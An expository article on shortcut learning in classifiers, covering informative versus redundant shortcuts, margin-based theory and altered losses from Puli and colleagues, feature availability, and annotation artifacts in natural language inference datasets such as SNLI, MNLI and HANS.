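The fragile coordinate in that two-dimensional dataset and the grass behind the blurry cows need different explanations. We can call a shortcut informative if, like the grass, it still helps predict the label once the intended feature is known, and redundant if, like the coordinate, it doesn't. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on a given distribution, uses an informative shortcut and ignores a redundant one. So if a model relies on a redundant shortcut, the cause must be the learning method or the limited number of examples, not the training distribution.

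### An informative shortcut

Suppose that the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The intended feature points to the right label 80% of the time and the shortcut 90% of the time, and for any given label their errors are independent. Four combinations are possible:

| | Intended feature right | Intended feature wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut right | 72% | 18% |
| Shortcut wrong | 8% | 2% |

The two features conflict in 18% + 8% = 26% of cases, and the shortcut is right in 18/26, or 69%, of them. The best guess therefore follows the shortcut in every conflict, which gives an accuracy of 72% + 18% = 90%. In symbols, with z for the shortcut's vote and c for the intended feature's vote (each +1 or −1), the Bayes-optimal classifier answers with the sign of

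2.20 z + 1.39 c,

where the weights are the logarithms of the odds that each feature is right, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. The intended feature never changes the answer. It only changes how confident the classifier should be, from 69% when the features conflict to 97% when they agree.

If the shortcut's reliability later drops to 10%, so does the classifier's accuracy, while a rule that used only the intended feature would still score 80%. More data of the same kind would not have helped, since a better estimate of the training distribution leads to the same rule. The labelled examples also contain no information about whether the correlation will reverse. A builder who thinks it will reverse with probability p should expect the shortcut's accuracy to be 0.90 − 0.80p, which is below 80% when p exceeds one in eight.

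Under the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a shortcut adds nothing once the model is in use, so its reliability here would drop to 50%, and so would the classifier's accuracy. If the reliability dropped to 10%, the old classifier would do even worse, but a retrained one could reverse the shortcut and score 90% again.

### A redundant shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why training picks up shortcuts in what they call perception tasks, where the intended feature settles the label. Hair colour in a photograph, for instance, settles whether the label should be "blond". They built an artificial version in which each example is a list of d numbers:

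- the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability;
- the shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise;
- the input is x = [B·z, y, δ], where δ stands for d − 2 numbers of random noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The second number in the input is the label itself, so a model that copies it is never wrong. The constant B is greater than 1, which makes the shortcut larger than the intended feature, so the shortcut's weight grows faster in training. Puli and colleagues included B because researchers had observed that networks usually learn shortcuts first.

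In their simulation, d was 300 and B was 10. They trained a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results, on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. They tested it on 1,000 new examples in which the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

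The errors fell mostly on examples whose shortcut points to the wrong label, which Puli and colleagues call the leftover group. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% in the leftover group. The model had still fitted the leftover examples in its training data, but it did so using noise, which is different in every new example.

The group figures also give the model's expected accuracy without any reversal. With the shortcut right in 90% of cases, the model would score about 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, while copying the second number would score 100%. A test on the training distribution would therefore show that the model had learned an inferior rule, unlike in the earlier example, where the informative shortcut was the best rule by the builders' own test.

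### Why a wide margin favours the shortcut

Puli and colleagues trace the result to the standard loss. Write the model's output as

f(x) = w_z·B·z + w_y·y + w_e·δ,

where w_z, w_y and w_e are the weights on the shortcut, the intended feature and the noise. The margin of an example is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the model becomes more confident in it. The standard loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), gets smaller as m grows but never reaches zero, so training goes on enlarging the margins long after every answer is right.

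Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if some linear rule separates the two classes, gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin rule. Among the rules that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

An invented case shows why a preference for small weights favours the shortcut. In this case, B = 10 and there are 100,000 examples, each with 40,000 noise numbers. The shortcut is wrong in 100 of them, the leftover examples. A rule that uses only the intended feature needs w_y = 1, so its squared weights sum to 1. A weight of 0.2 on the shortcut adds only 0.04 to the sum of squared weights. It adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the margin of each example where the shortcut is right, but subtracts 2 from the margin of each leftover example.

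Weights on the noise can correct the leftover examples. To get these weights, we multiply the noise in each of the 100 leftover examples by its label, add the results, and scale the sum by 0.0001. Each leftover example's own noise is part of that sum, so its margin rises by about 0.0001 × 40,000 = 4, to about 2. For every other example, the products mostly cancel, leaving a random error of about 0.2. The noise weights add 0.04 to the sum of squared weights, bringing it to 0.08. The rule then fits all 100,000 examples with less than a tenth of the squared weights required to fit them with the intended feature. However, a new leftover example's noise is not part of the sum, so its margin stays at about −2.

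The first theorem in the paper gives conditions under which this always happens. Let n be the number of training examples and k the number of leftover ones. There are constants C1, C2 and N0 such that if

n > N0, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C1·k·log(3n) and B > C2·√(d/k),

then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the maximum-margin rule satisfies

B·w_z > w_y.

If the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions, and the shortcut is large enough, the model relies more on the shortcut than on a feature that equals the label. Its accuracy on new leftover examples is then at most 50%, because their average margin, w_y − B·w_z, is negative.

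A corollary extends this to models with fewer weights than examples, which researchers had often considered safe from shortcuts. For these models, the share of leftover examples must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/log(3n) as the sample grows. The other conditions are also demanding. In the simulation, k is about 100 and k·log(3n) is about 800, so the theorem covers the simulation's 300 dimensions only if C1 is below about 0.37. The simulation is better read as separate evidence that the effect also appears in less extreme conditions.

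### Losses that even out the margins

A rule that uses only the intended feature gives every example the same margin, because the feature is equally decisive in all of them. The second theorem of Puli and colleagues shows that, in their data, the reverse also holds. If d < n and every training example has the same positive margin b, then the weights must be

w = [0, b, 0, …, 0],

with everything on the intended feature. Equal margins impose n equations on d weights, and only this solution satisfies them all. The sample must contain at least one leftover example, since otherwise the shortcut and the intended feature are identical in it and any division of weight between them would do.

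They therefore designed losses that stop falling once the margin is large enough. One, σ-damp, replaces the margin m in the standard loss with m·(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and T is a constant. This grows until m is about 1.28T and then shrinks, so the loss is lowest when every margin is about 1.28T. Another, σ-stitch, uses the standard loss up to a chosen margin and penalises larger margins. The last two add a penalty for large outputs, either λ·log(1 + f(x)²) or λ·f(x)². The squared penalty was already known as spectral decoupling (SD). On the simulated data, σ-damp brought test accuracy close to 100%.

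They also tried the losses on three common datasets. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background, which is usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is sex. In CivilComments, it must recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is mentions of certain demographic groups. The table gives accuracy in the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land. "Groups" means that the researchers chose each method's settings using validation examples that had the shortcut marked, and "labels" means that the examples had only the ordinary labels.

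| | CelebA, groups | CelebA, labels | Waterbirds, groups | Waterbirds, labels | CivilComments, groups | CivilComments, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 74.8% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
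| Squared penalty (SD) | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 53.4% |

Just Train Twice, an earlier method, uses a first model's errors to estimate which examples belong to the leftover group, then gives them more weight in a second round of training. It worked well on CivilComments with marked examples and badly without them. All four altered losses beat the standard one in every column. The figures average only two training runs, and the standard loss's results on CelebA varied widely between them (a standard deviation of 9.4 points with marked examples). Its worst-group accuracy there also changed by more than 20 points depending on the training step size and the penalty on large weights. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both stop the margins from growing, so ordinary training can unintentionally reproduce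 part of the effect of their losses.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that the preference for wide margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They studied linear models on clustered data in which most clusters carry the shortcut. They trained with squared error, (y − f(x))², which already penalises margins above 1, and the shortcut still dominated. Adding a squared penalty to this loss did not change the decision boundary. When they added a very strong version of the same penalty to the standard loss, the boundary approached the squared-error boundary.

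Their formula shows what drives this. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the weight on the direction of a cluster with share π of the data is, apart from its sign,

π / (v + π),

where v is the variance within clusters. Let two clusters with the shortcut hold 45% of the data each and two without it 5% each. If v is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the small clusters count almost as much as the large ones. If v is 0.5, they are 0.47 and 0.09.

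This limits the scope of Puli and colleagues' result but does not contradict it. In their data, a linear rule can reach a squared error of exactly zero, which means every margin is 1, and by their second theorem all the weight then goes to the intended feature. In Lim and colleagues' clustered data, the examples scatter around the cluster centres, so no linear rule gives them all the same margin. Evening out the margins reliably removes a shortcut only if the model can compute the intended feature cleanly.

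### Features that are easy to extract

The constant B in the simulation represents a general property that *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls availability. A feature's availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input, which depends, for example, on how many pixels it covers. Its predictivity is the probability that it indicates the right label.

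Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden values, a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a less predictive shortcut, and spread both over 100 input numbers. They could enlarge the shortcut without making it more predictive. Within each class the two values had a correlation of 0.6, which puts the data between the two cases described so far. The shortcut would be exactly redundant at a predictivity of about 0.78. At 0.85, the Bayes-optimal classifier gives it about 40% of the weight it gives the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the Bayes-optimal classifier did, on a scale from −1 to +1.

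Networks often relied on the shortcut too much, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. When the shortcut's availability was high enough, they relied on it more than on the more predictive feature. Deeper networks had more bias. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

A theorem supports the claim that availability affects linear and nonlinear networks differently. In a linear network, a feature's availability, a, has no effect on which feature the prediction is more sensitive to. In a network with one layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs), the prediction is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where μ is the distance of each class average from zero and increases with predictivity. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, their μ values are 1.04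 and 1.28, so the prediction is more sensitive to the shortcut when it is at least 1.24 times as available as the core feature. The proof assumes a very wide network and little variation within each class, and it replaces the exact formula for the network with a quadratic approximation.

A linear model can also have a shortcut bias if it has enough irrelevant inputs, which explains the apparent conflict with Puli and colleagues, whose biased model was linear. The inputs in their simulation included 298 noise numbers, which the model could use to memorise the exceptions. The inputs of Hermann and colleagues contain only the two features, so a linear model has nothing with which to memorise the exceptions.

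Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They sampled the Waterbirds dataset so that the bird had a predictivity of 0.99, and they varied the background's predictivity. An ordinary image network relied on the background much more than the Bayes-optimal classifier would. When they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour, the network correctly classified more of the birds shown against the wrong background.

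### Why the shortcut comes first

Several theory papers from 2026 follow the weights during training to explain why the shortcut gets ahead. The simplest condition comes from Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. If the shortcut has strength β_s, the intended feature has strength β_c, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, the shortcut dominates early training when

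β_s·(2α − 1) > β_c.

The shortcut needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature at α = 0.95, but twice as strong at α = 0.75. The result holds for very wide networks, which behave nearly like linear models, and only up to some point in training. Until then, the model gets the majority right on average and the exceptions wrong, but the result does not show what the network relies on in the end.

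LaBonte and Muthukumar go further in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* by analysing a truly nonlinear network to the end of training. Each input is a list of d values of +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples.

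One result concerns a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially and soon gives most examples large margins. Those examples then hardly affect the weights, so the network stops learning the XOR rule. After as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions as d increases. Memorising exceptions can't explain this result, because every batch contains new examples.

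The proof requires the exceptions to become rarer as d grows, with λ much smaller than 1/log(d). For a fixed λ, simulations suggest that the network can learn XOR later, in a separate group of units, without losing the shortcut. A simplified calculation for a single unit gives the rate at which the XOR rule then grows as

R = 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is 0.40 if one example in ten is an exception and 0.09 if one in a hundred is. By this account, how long the network keeps using the shortcut depends mostly on how rare the exceptions are.

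Batch size may affect whether a network learns the shortcut or the intended feature. Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to treat training examples as players that choose between strengthening a shortcut part and a core part of the network. In their model, gradient descent on the whole dataset ends with the shortcut, while gradient descent on small batches ends with the core feature. They assume that the two parts already exist and don't overlap, which is close to assuming that the network has learned both features. On coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut, small batches raised accuracy only from 97.10% to 98.06%. This is weak evidence about shortcuts because the test data came from the same distribution as the training data.

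Many researchers summarise such findings as a simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests that networks may instead favour patterns that are frequent in the data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, may make simple patterns frequent. Puli and colleagues add that simplicity cannot explain their simulation, where both features are linear, or why a network that learned the shortcut first doesn't replace it later.

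### Whether the sample left the choice open

Someone who blames the task can object that learners train on a sample, and a redundant shortcut is redundant only over the full distribution. In the simulation, the sample was 1,000 examples, and the memorising rule fitted them as well as the intended rule did.

That is true of the training examples, but the builders' goal was accuracy on new ones, where the memorising rule scores about 84% and the intended rule 100%, so in this sense the learner did worse at the stated task. The objection is stronger when it concerns the number of training examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections. Its theory predicts that a learner will move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature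 once there are enough examples to justify the longer rule, and networks did this on a partly artificial benchmark.

If a shortcut is wrong 10% of the time, correcting it takes about 0.47 bits per example. An intended rule that needs no corrections but takes 500 more bits to write down than the shortcut therefore gives a shorter total description after about 1,070 examples. If the shortcut is wrong only 1% of the time, this takes about 6,200 examples. If the shortcut is never wrong, its total description stays shorter no matter how many examples there are.

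More data therefore helps only if it contains exceptions to the shortcut. In 2020, Shah and colleagues tested data with no exceptions by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, so that each half predicted the label perfectly. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, the simpler half. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports, from a different analysis of this task, that the networks do pick up information about the photographs, even though their final answers had seemed to ignore it. The objection succeeds here, as it does for the stars and moons, because the labels don't favour the photograph over the digit, and neither would the altered losses of Puli and colleagues.

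### Whether a better loss only adds the builders' wishes

A related objection is that a loss that leads to the intended feature is a way of specifying what the builders want. If so, its success would show that the original task description was incomplete.

The margin losses do add the assumption that some feature determines the label for every example, but the builders don't have to name that feature. If the grass had predicted the animal perfectly and the animal's shape had been right only 90% of the time, the same losses would have favoured the grass. The builders may reasonably make this assumption for hair colour, but not for blurry pictures of cows. They contribute more information when they use marked examples to choose the settings, because the marks identify the shortcut. The improvements in the "labels" columns of the table therefore answer the objection better.

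The standard loss favors some features over others, and so does the optimizer, the procedure that uses the calculated errors to update the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with a newer optimizer, Muon, on handwritten digits with one extra pixel as the shortcut. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it concentrated on the stronger feature, the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned both features at the same rate. Builders who keep the default settings therefore also favor some features, usually without knowing which.

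### Which case real datasets resemble

Waterbirds comes closest to having a redundant shortcut, by design. Researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched the bird in 95% of images, and the label depends only on the bird. As expected, Lim and colleagues found that in Waterbirds and CelebA the shortcut predicted the label less well than the intended feature but was more available to the network. However, they identified the shortcut from the network's own predictions, so it is not surprising that the network learned it easily.

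A network trained on data with a shortcut can lose information about the intended feature. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained parts of a network on pictures with a shortcut and the other parts on the same pictures without it. The layers near the input reduced accuracy mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later layers mostly by losing features that would have helped on clean pictures. No single block of layers accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. The balance between layers varied across datasets and network designs, which makes a general remedy less likely.

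Photographs that nobody composed are harder to categorize, because one collection can contain clear pictures in which the background is redundant and blurry ones in which it is informative. An animal's label depends on its species, but if the animal is dark or distant, its pixels may not be enough to identify the species, and then the background adds information. The ImageNet experiment on backgrounds that Janouskova and colleagues cite suggests that this is common, although its object-only classifier may have missed visible details.

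Wrong or doubtful labels do not by themselves make a shortcut informative. Puli and colleagues note that the Bayes-optimal classifier still ignores the shortcut if the label is independent of the rest of the input given the intended feature. They also concede that some CivilComments labels are ambiguous, so there may be no feature that determines them. But if annotators were more likely to label a doubtful comment toxic when it mentioned a particular group, the mention helps predict the label, and the most accurate model will use it.

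## Clues left in language data by the people who wrote it

The CivilComments annotators labelled comments that other people had written. In the two best-known datasets for natural language inference (NLI), the annotators also wrote half of each example, so their habits shaped the text as well as the labels.

An NLI example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Its label is "entailment" if the premise supports the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. The hypothesis "A man is sleeping" can have any of these labels, depending on the premise. A model should therefore need both sentences, but in 2018 two groups of researchers found that models can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

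### How the workers wrote the hypotheses

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the older dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are captions of photographs from Flickr. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the captions without seeing the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote three more: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This made the three labels equally common.

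In the instructions' example, a worker given the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" could write "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed in 58%. Because the workers read both sentences, this check could catch a wrong label but not a hypothesis that reveals its label on its own.

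In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same procedure to build MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset of 433,000 pairs. The premises come from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls, and 387 workers wrote the hypotheses. Williams and colleagues noticed that 48% of the pairs containing a negation were contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. They suggested that their models might be using negation to predict the label.

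A worker who has to write many false sentences can save effort by adding "not" or by describing an active person as asleep. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were typical of contradictions. So was "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailments, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added details or purposes that the premise did not mention, which also made these sentences longer.

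Several of these habits match the example in the SNLI instructions, which includes the words "animals" and "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues suggest that this example primed the workers. The workers followed their instructions, which didn't require them to keep the hypothesis from revealing the label.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels by training a simple text classifier without the premises. Its only inputs are the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues independently did the same with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

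| Test examples | Baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, kinds of text also used in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The clues persist in kinds of text the classifier had not trained on, as we would expect if they come from the workers and not the premises. Poliak and colleagues also tested eight other datasets, and their network beat the baseline on six of the ten. In one of these, a program had produced many of the false hypotheses by replacing a word, which often made them ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it correctly labelled as not entailed. Clues can therefore come from automatic procedures as well as people's habits.

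Gururangan and colleagues then asked whether models that receive both sentences owed their scores to the same clues. They called the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right easy and the rest hard. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues and that researchers had overestimated progress.

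The drop of about 20 points is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Some hard examples may be difficult for reasons unrelated to clues, such as an ambiguous premise. The hard examples are also, by definition, the ones the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that used only the same clues in the same way would have scored zero on them. A score of 72.7% suggests that the model got a good deal of information from the premise.

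### A clue that needs both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect clues that depend on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned three rules from such pairs:

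- A premise entails any hypothesis that uses only its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- A premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

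The MNLI training data contain 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time where it applies. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. These examples may be only weak evidence against the rule, because a model could keep it and learn a separate one for negation.

McCoy and colleagues built a stress test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI almost always answered "entailment". Where the rules fail, the models' accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while random guessing would give 50%. One of the four, BERT, then a leading language model, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and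 "The lawyer saw the doctor".

Difficulty alone does not explain this. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on a sample of HANS, but they scored about the same on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they were evidently not following the three rules.

McCoy and colleagues considered whether the data or the models were at fault and found evidence that both were. Three models had the same training data, but the one that receives each sentence's grammatical structure did better than the other two on some of the pairs. The other two had therefore not used some of the evidence against the rules in that data. But earlier tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so its 0% on swapped sentences suggests that training on MNLI had not taught it how that distinction affects the label.

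McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples hardly changed (84.1% before and 84.4% after). Word overlap therefore resembles the redundant shortcuts in Puli and colleagues' simulation, since a model that understood both sentences would not need it, and adding exceptions made models rely on it less. But new examples can introduce new shortcuts. When McCoy and colleagues left passive sentences that entail their hypothesis out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on such sentences, probably because the data still contained many passives that do not entail their hypothesis.

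### Whether any single word should predict the label

Gururangan and colleagues had found their telltale words by ranking words by how strongly each was associated with a label. Such a ranking does not settle which associations are illegitimate. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a general criterion. They argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, because the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They call a task a competency problem if, for every simple feature x and every label y,

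p(y | x) = 1 / (number of labels).

In NLI, each label should therefore have a probability of one third whichever word the example contains.

Gardner and colleagues do not say that it is always wrong for a model to use the word "amazing" as a clue. The word is useful for sorting film reviews accurately. But if the goal is to build a machine that understands how people express opinions, the word lets the machine score well without that understanding. The same reviews and labels can serve either goal, so we can't tell from the data alone whether the word is a legitimate feature.

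To find words that violate the criterion, they use a standard test for proportions. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ the expected share. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

which is the distance between the observed and expected shares, measured in standard errors. Suppose that a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses and 600 of them are contradictions. The expected share is one third, so the standard error is √(0.2222/1,000) = 0.0149, and z = (0.6 − 0.3333)/0.0149 = 17.9.

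SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some would have a fairly high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a z threshold of about 5, which limits the probability of even one false alarm to 1%. A word that occurs 20 times exceeds this threshold only if about 86% of its occurrences have the same label. The required share falls to 41% for a word that occurs 1,000 times and 34.1% for one that occurs 100,000 times.

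The test detects slight imbalances in very common words, which earlier rankings had missed. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for neutral pairs, and "there" had the highest for entailments. But a high z does not mean that a word is very useful for predicting the label. Knowing that a word appears with one label 34.1% of the time improves the accuracy of a guess by less than one percentage point.

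Gardner and colleagues also tested whether a model had learned these associations. They took a language model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as its entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher average probability on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats a word in a real sentence.

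### How a habit becomes a statistical pattern

Gardner and colleagues describe annotator bias with a simple model. A worker draws examples from an unbiased source, in which a word appears equally often with each of two labels. Whenever the word appears with the label that the worker does not associate with it, the worker discards the example with probability r and draws again. For every example that survives with the favoured label, 1 − r survive with the other, so the word's share of the favoured label is

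1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is 50% if r is 0, 67% if r is one half, and 100% if r is 1. With three labels, the same reasoning gives a share of 1/(1 + 2(1 − r)). A worker who discards two thirds of the entailments and neutral sentences containing the word in the example above would therefore produce its 60% share of contradictions.

The model describes the result of workers' habits, not the actual process they follow. It shows why collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. The share depends only on r, so it stays at 60% however many examples the workers write, while z grows with the square root of n. With 4,000 occurrences instead of 1,000, z would double to 35.8.

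Using more workers helps only if their biases differ, since opposite biases can cancel out. About 2,500 workers contributed to SNLI, but all of them had read the same example about two dogs. Gardner and colleagues recommend reducing such priming, for instance by using pictures as prompts or giving each worker random words to include.

### Correlation without influence, and influence without correlation

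The criterion treats every correlation between a word and a label as spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that these correlations have different causes and that only some of them are a concern. The argument uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, in which each sentence names a dish, followed by "is" or "isn't" and an adjective, and the label is the reviewer's opinion.

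Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so 70% of the sentences about pizza are favourable. The word "pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in any sentence would not change the opinion. This is a spurious correlation in the ordinary sense, and it could reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza.

"Delicious" also predicts the label, but for a different reason. The word is favourable, and people negate less than half of their sentences. The resulting correlation involves no bias in any reasonable sense. Suppose that people negate the verb in 10% of favourable sentences and 10% of unfavourable ones. Most reviewers who like the food will write "is delicious", and a few who dislike it will write "isn't delicious". If the two opinions are equally common, 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective are favourable.

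The correlation disappears if reviewers negate exactly half of their sentences of each kind. "Delicious" and "isn't" then each appear equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so both words pass Gardner and colleagues' test. Yet changing either word in a sentence still reverses the opinion, because the label depends on the two words together, as in the XOR task.

So a word's correlation with the label, or lack of one, doesn't show whether the word affects the label. Eisenstein adds that exact balance becomes less likely as the grammar grows, so nearly every word in real language will fail the criterion. The test can list words that may be spurious, but someone who knows the task has to decide which of them are. This seems right, and it weakens the hope that a statistical test could identify which features a model should ignore.

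### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Negation is the best-known clue in NLI data, and it is also part of what sentences mean. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, therefore separate it from irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review. They use two quantities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the feature.
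- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

If replacing "not" changes the correct label in 80 of 100 contradictions that contain it, the word's probability of necessity for contradiction is 0.8. If adding "not" to 100 other examples turns 30 of them into contradictions, its probability of sufficiency is 0.3. Both probabilities would be close to zero for the director's name. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the degree that it is not sufficient, so both features are spurious in their sense. But a good model should ignore the name and has to use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

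The two kinds of feature need different tests. A researcher can replace a director's name with another name and check that the model's answer stays the same. Removing or replacing "not" should often change the answer, so the researcher must instead keep the word and change the context, which can cause other problems.

Joshi and colleagues trained models on MNLI and tested them on pairs from HANS with high word overlap but no entailment. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored 56.2% on these pairs and 93.6% on pairs from MNLI. The original BERT scored 12.9% on the HANS pairs and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar grammar, rather than reliance on word overlap, may explain part of the models' poor performance.

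The result from the MNLI pairs could be wrong in the other direction. Joshi and colleagues counted a pair as high-overlap if more than 80% of the hypothesis's words were in the premise, so the hypothesis could still contain an extra word that hints at the label. Many of the exceptions that McCoy and colleagues found in the MNLI training data also contained a negation, so a model could get such pairs right by letting the negation override the word overlap. The extent of the problem probably lies between the two results.

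Negation can be a legitimate signal of contradiction, but in these datasets it is also partly an artifact, because workers who needed a contradiction added "not" more often than ordinary writers would. A model trained on the data will learn both. It has failed if it ignores the premise whenever "not" appears, but not merely because its answer depends on the word.

### Whether a dataset can be free of clues

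If single words are the problem, the dataset's builders could add or remove examples until every word is equally common with every label. Gururangan and colleagues warned early on that crude filtering can backfire. If builders remove every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" are all labeled neutral or entailment, so the word becomes a clue to those labels.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that even careful balancing fails. A training set might label "very good" and "not bad" as favourable, and "very bad" and "not good" as unfavourable. Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset is balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does. It would then wrongly label "not very good" as favourable because the phrase contains "very good".

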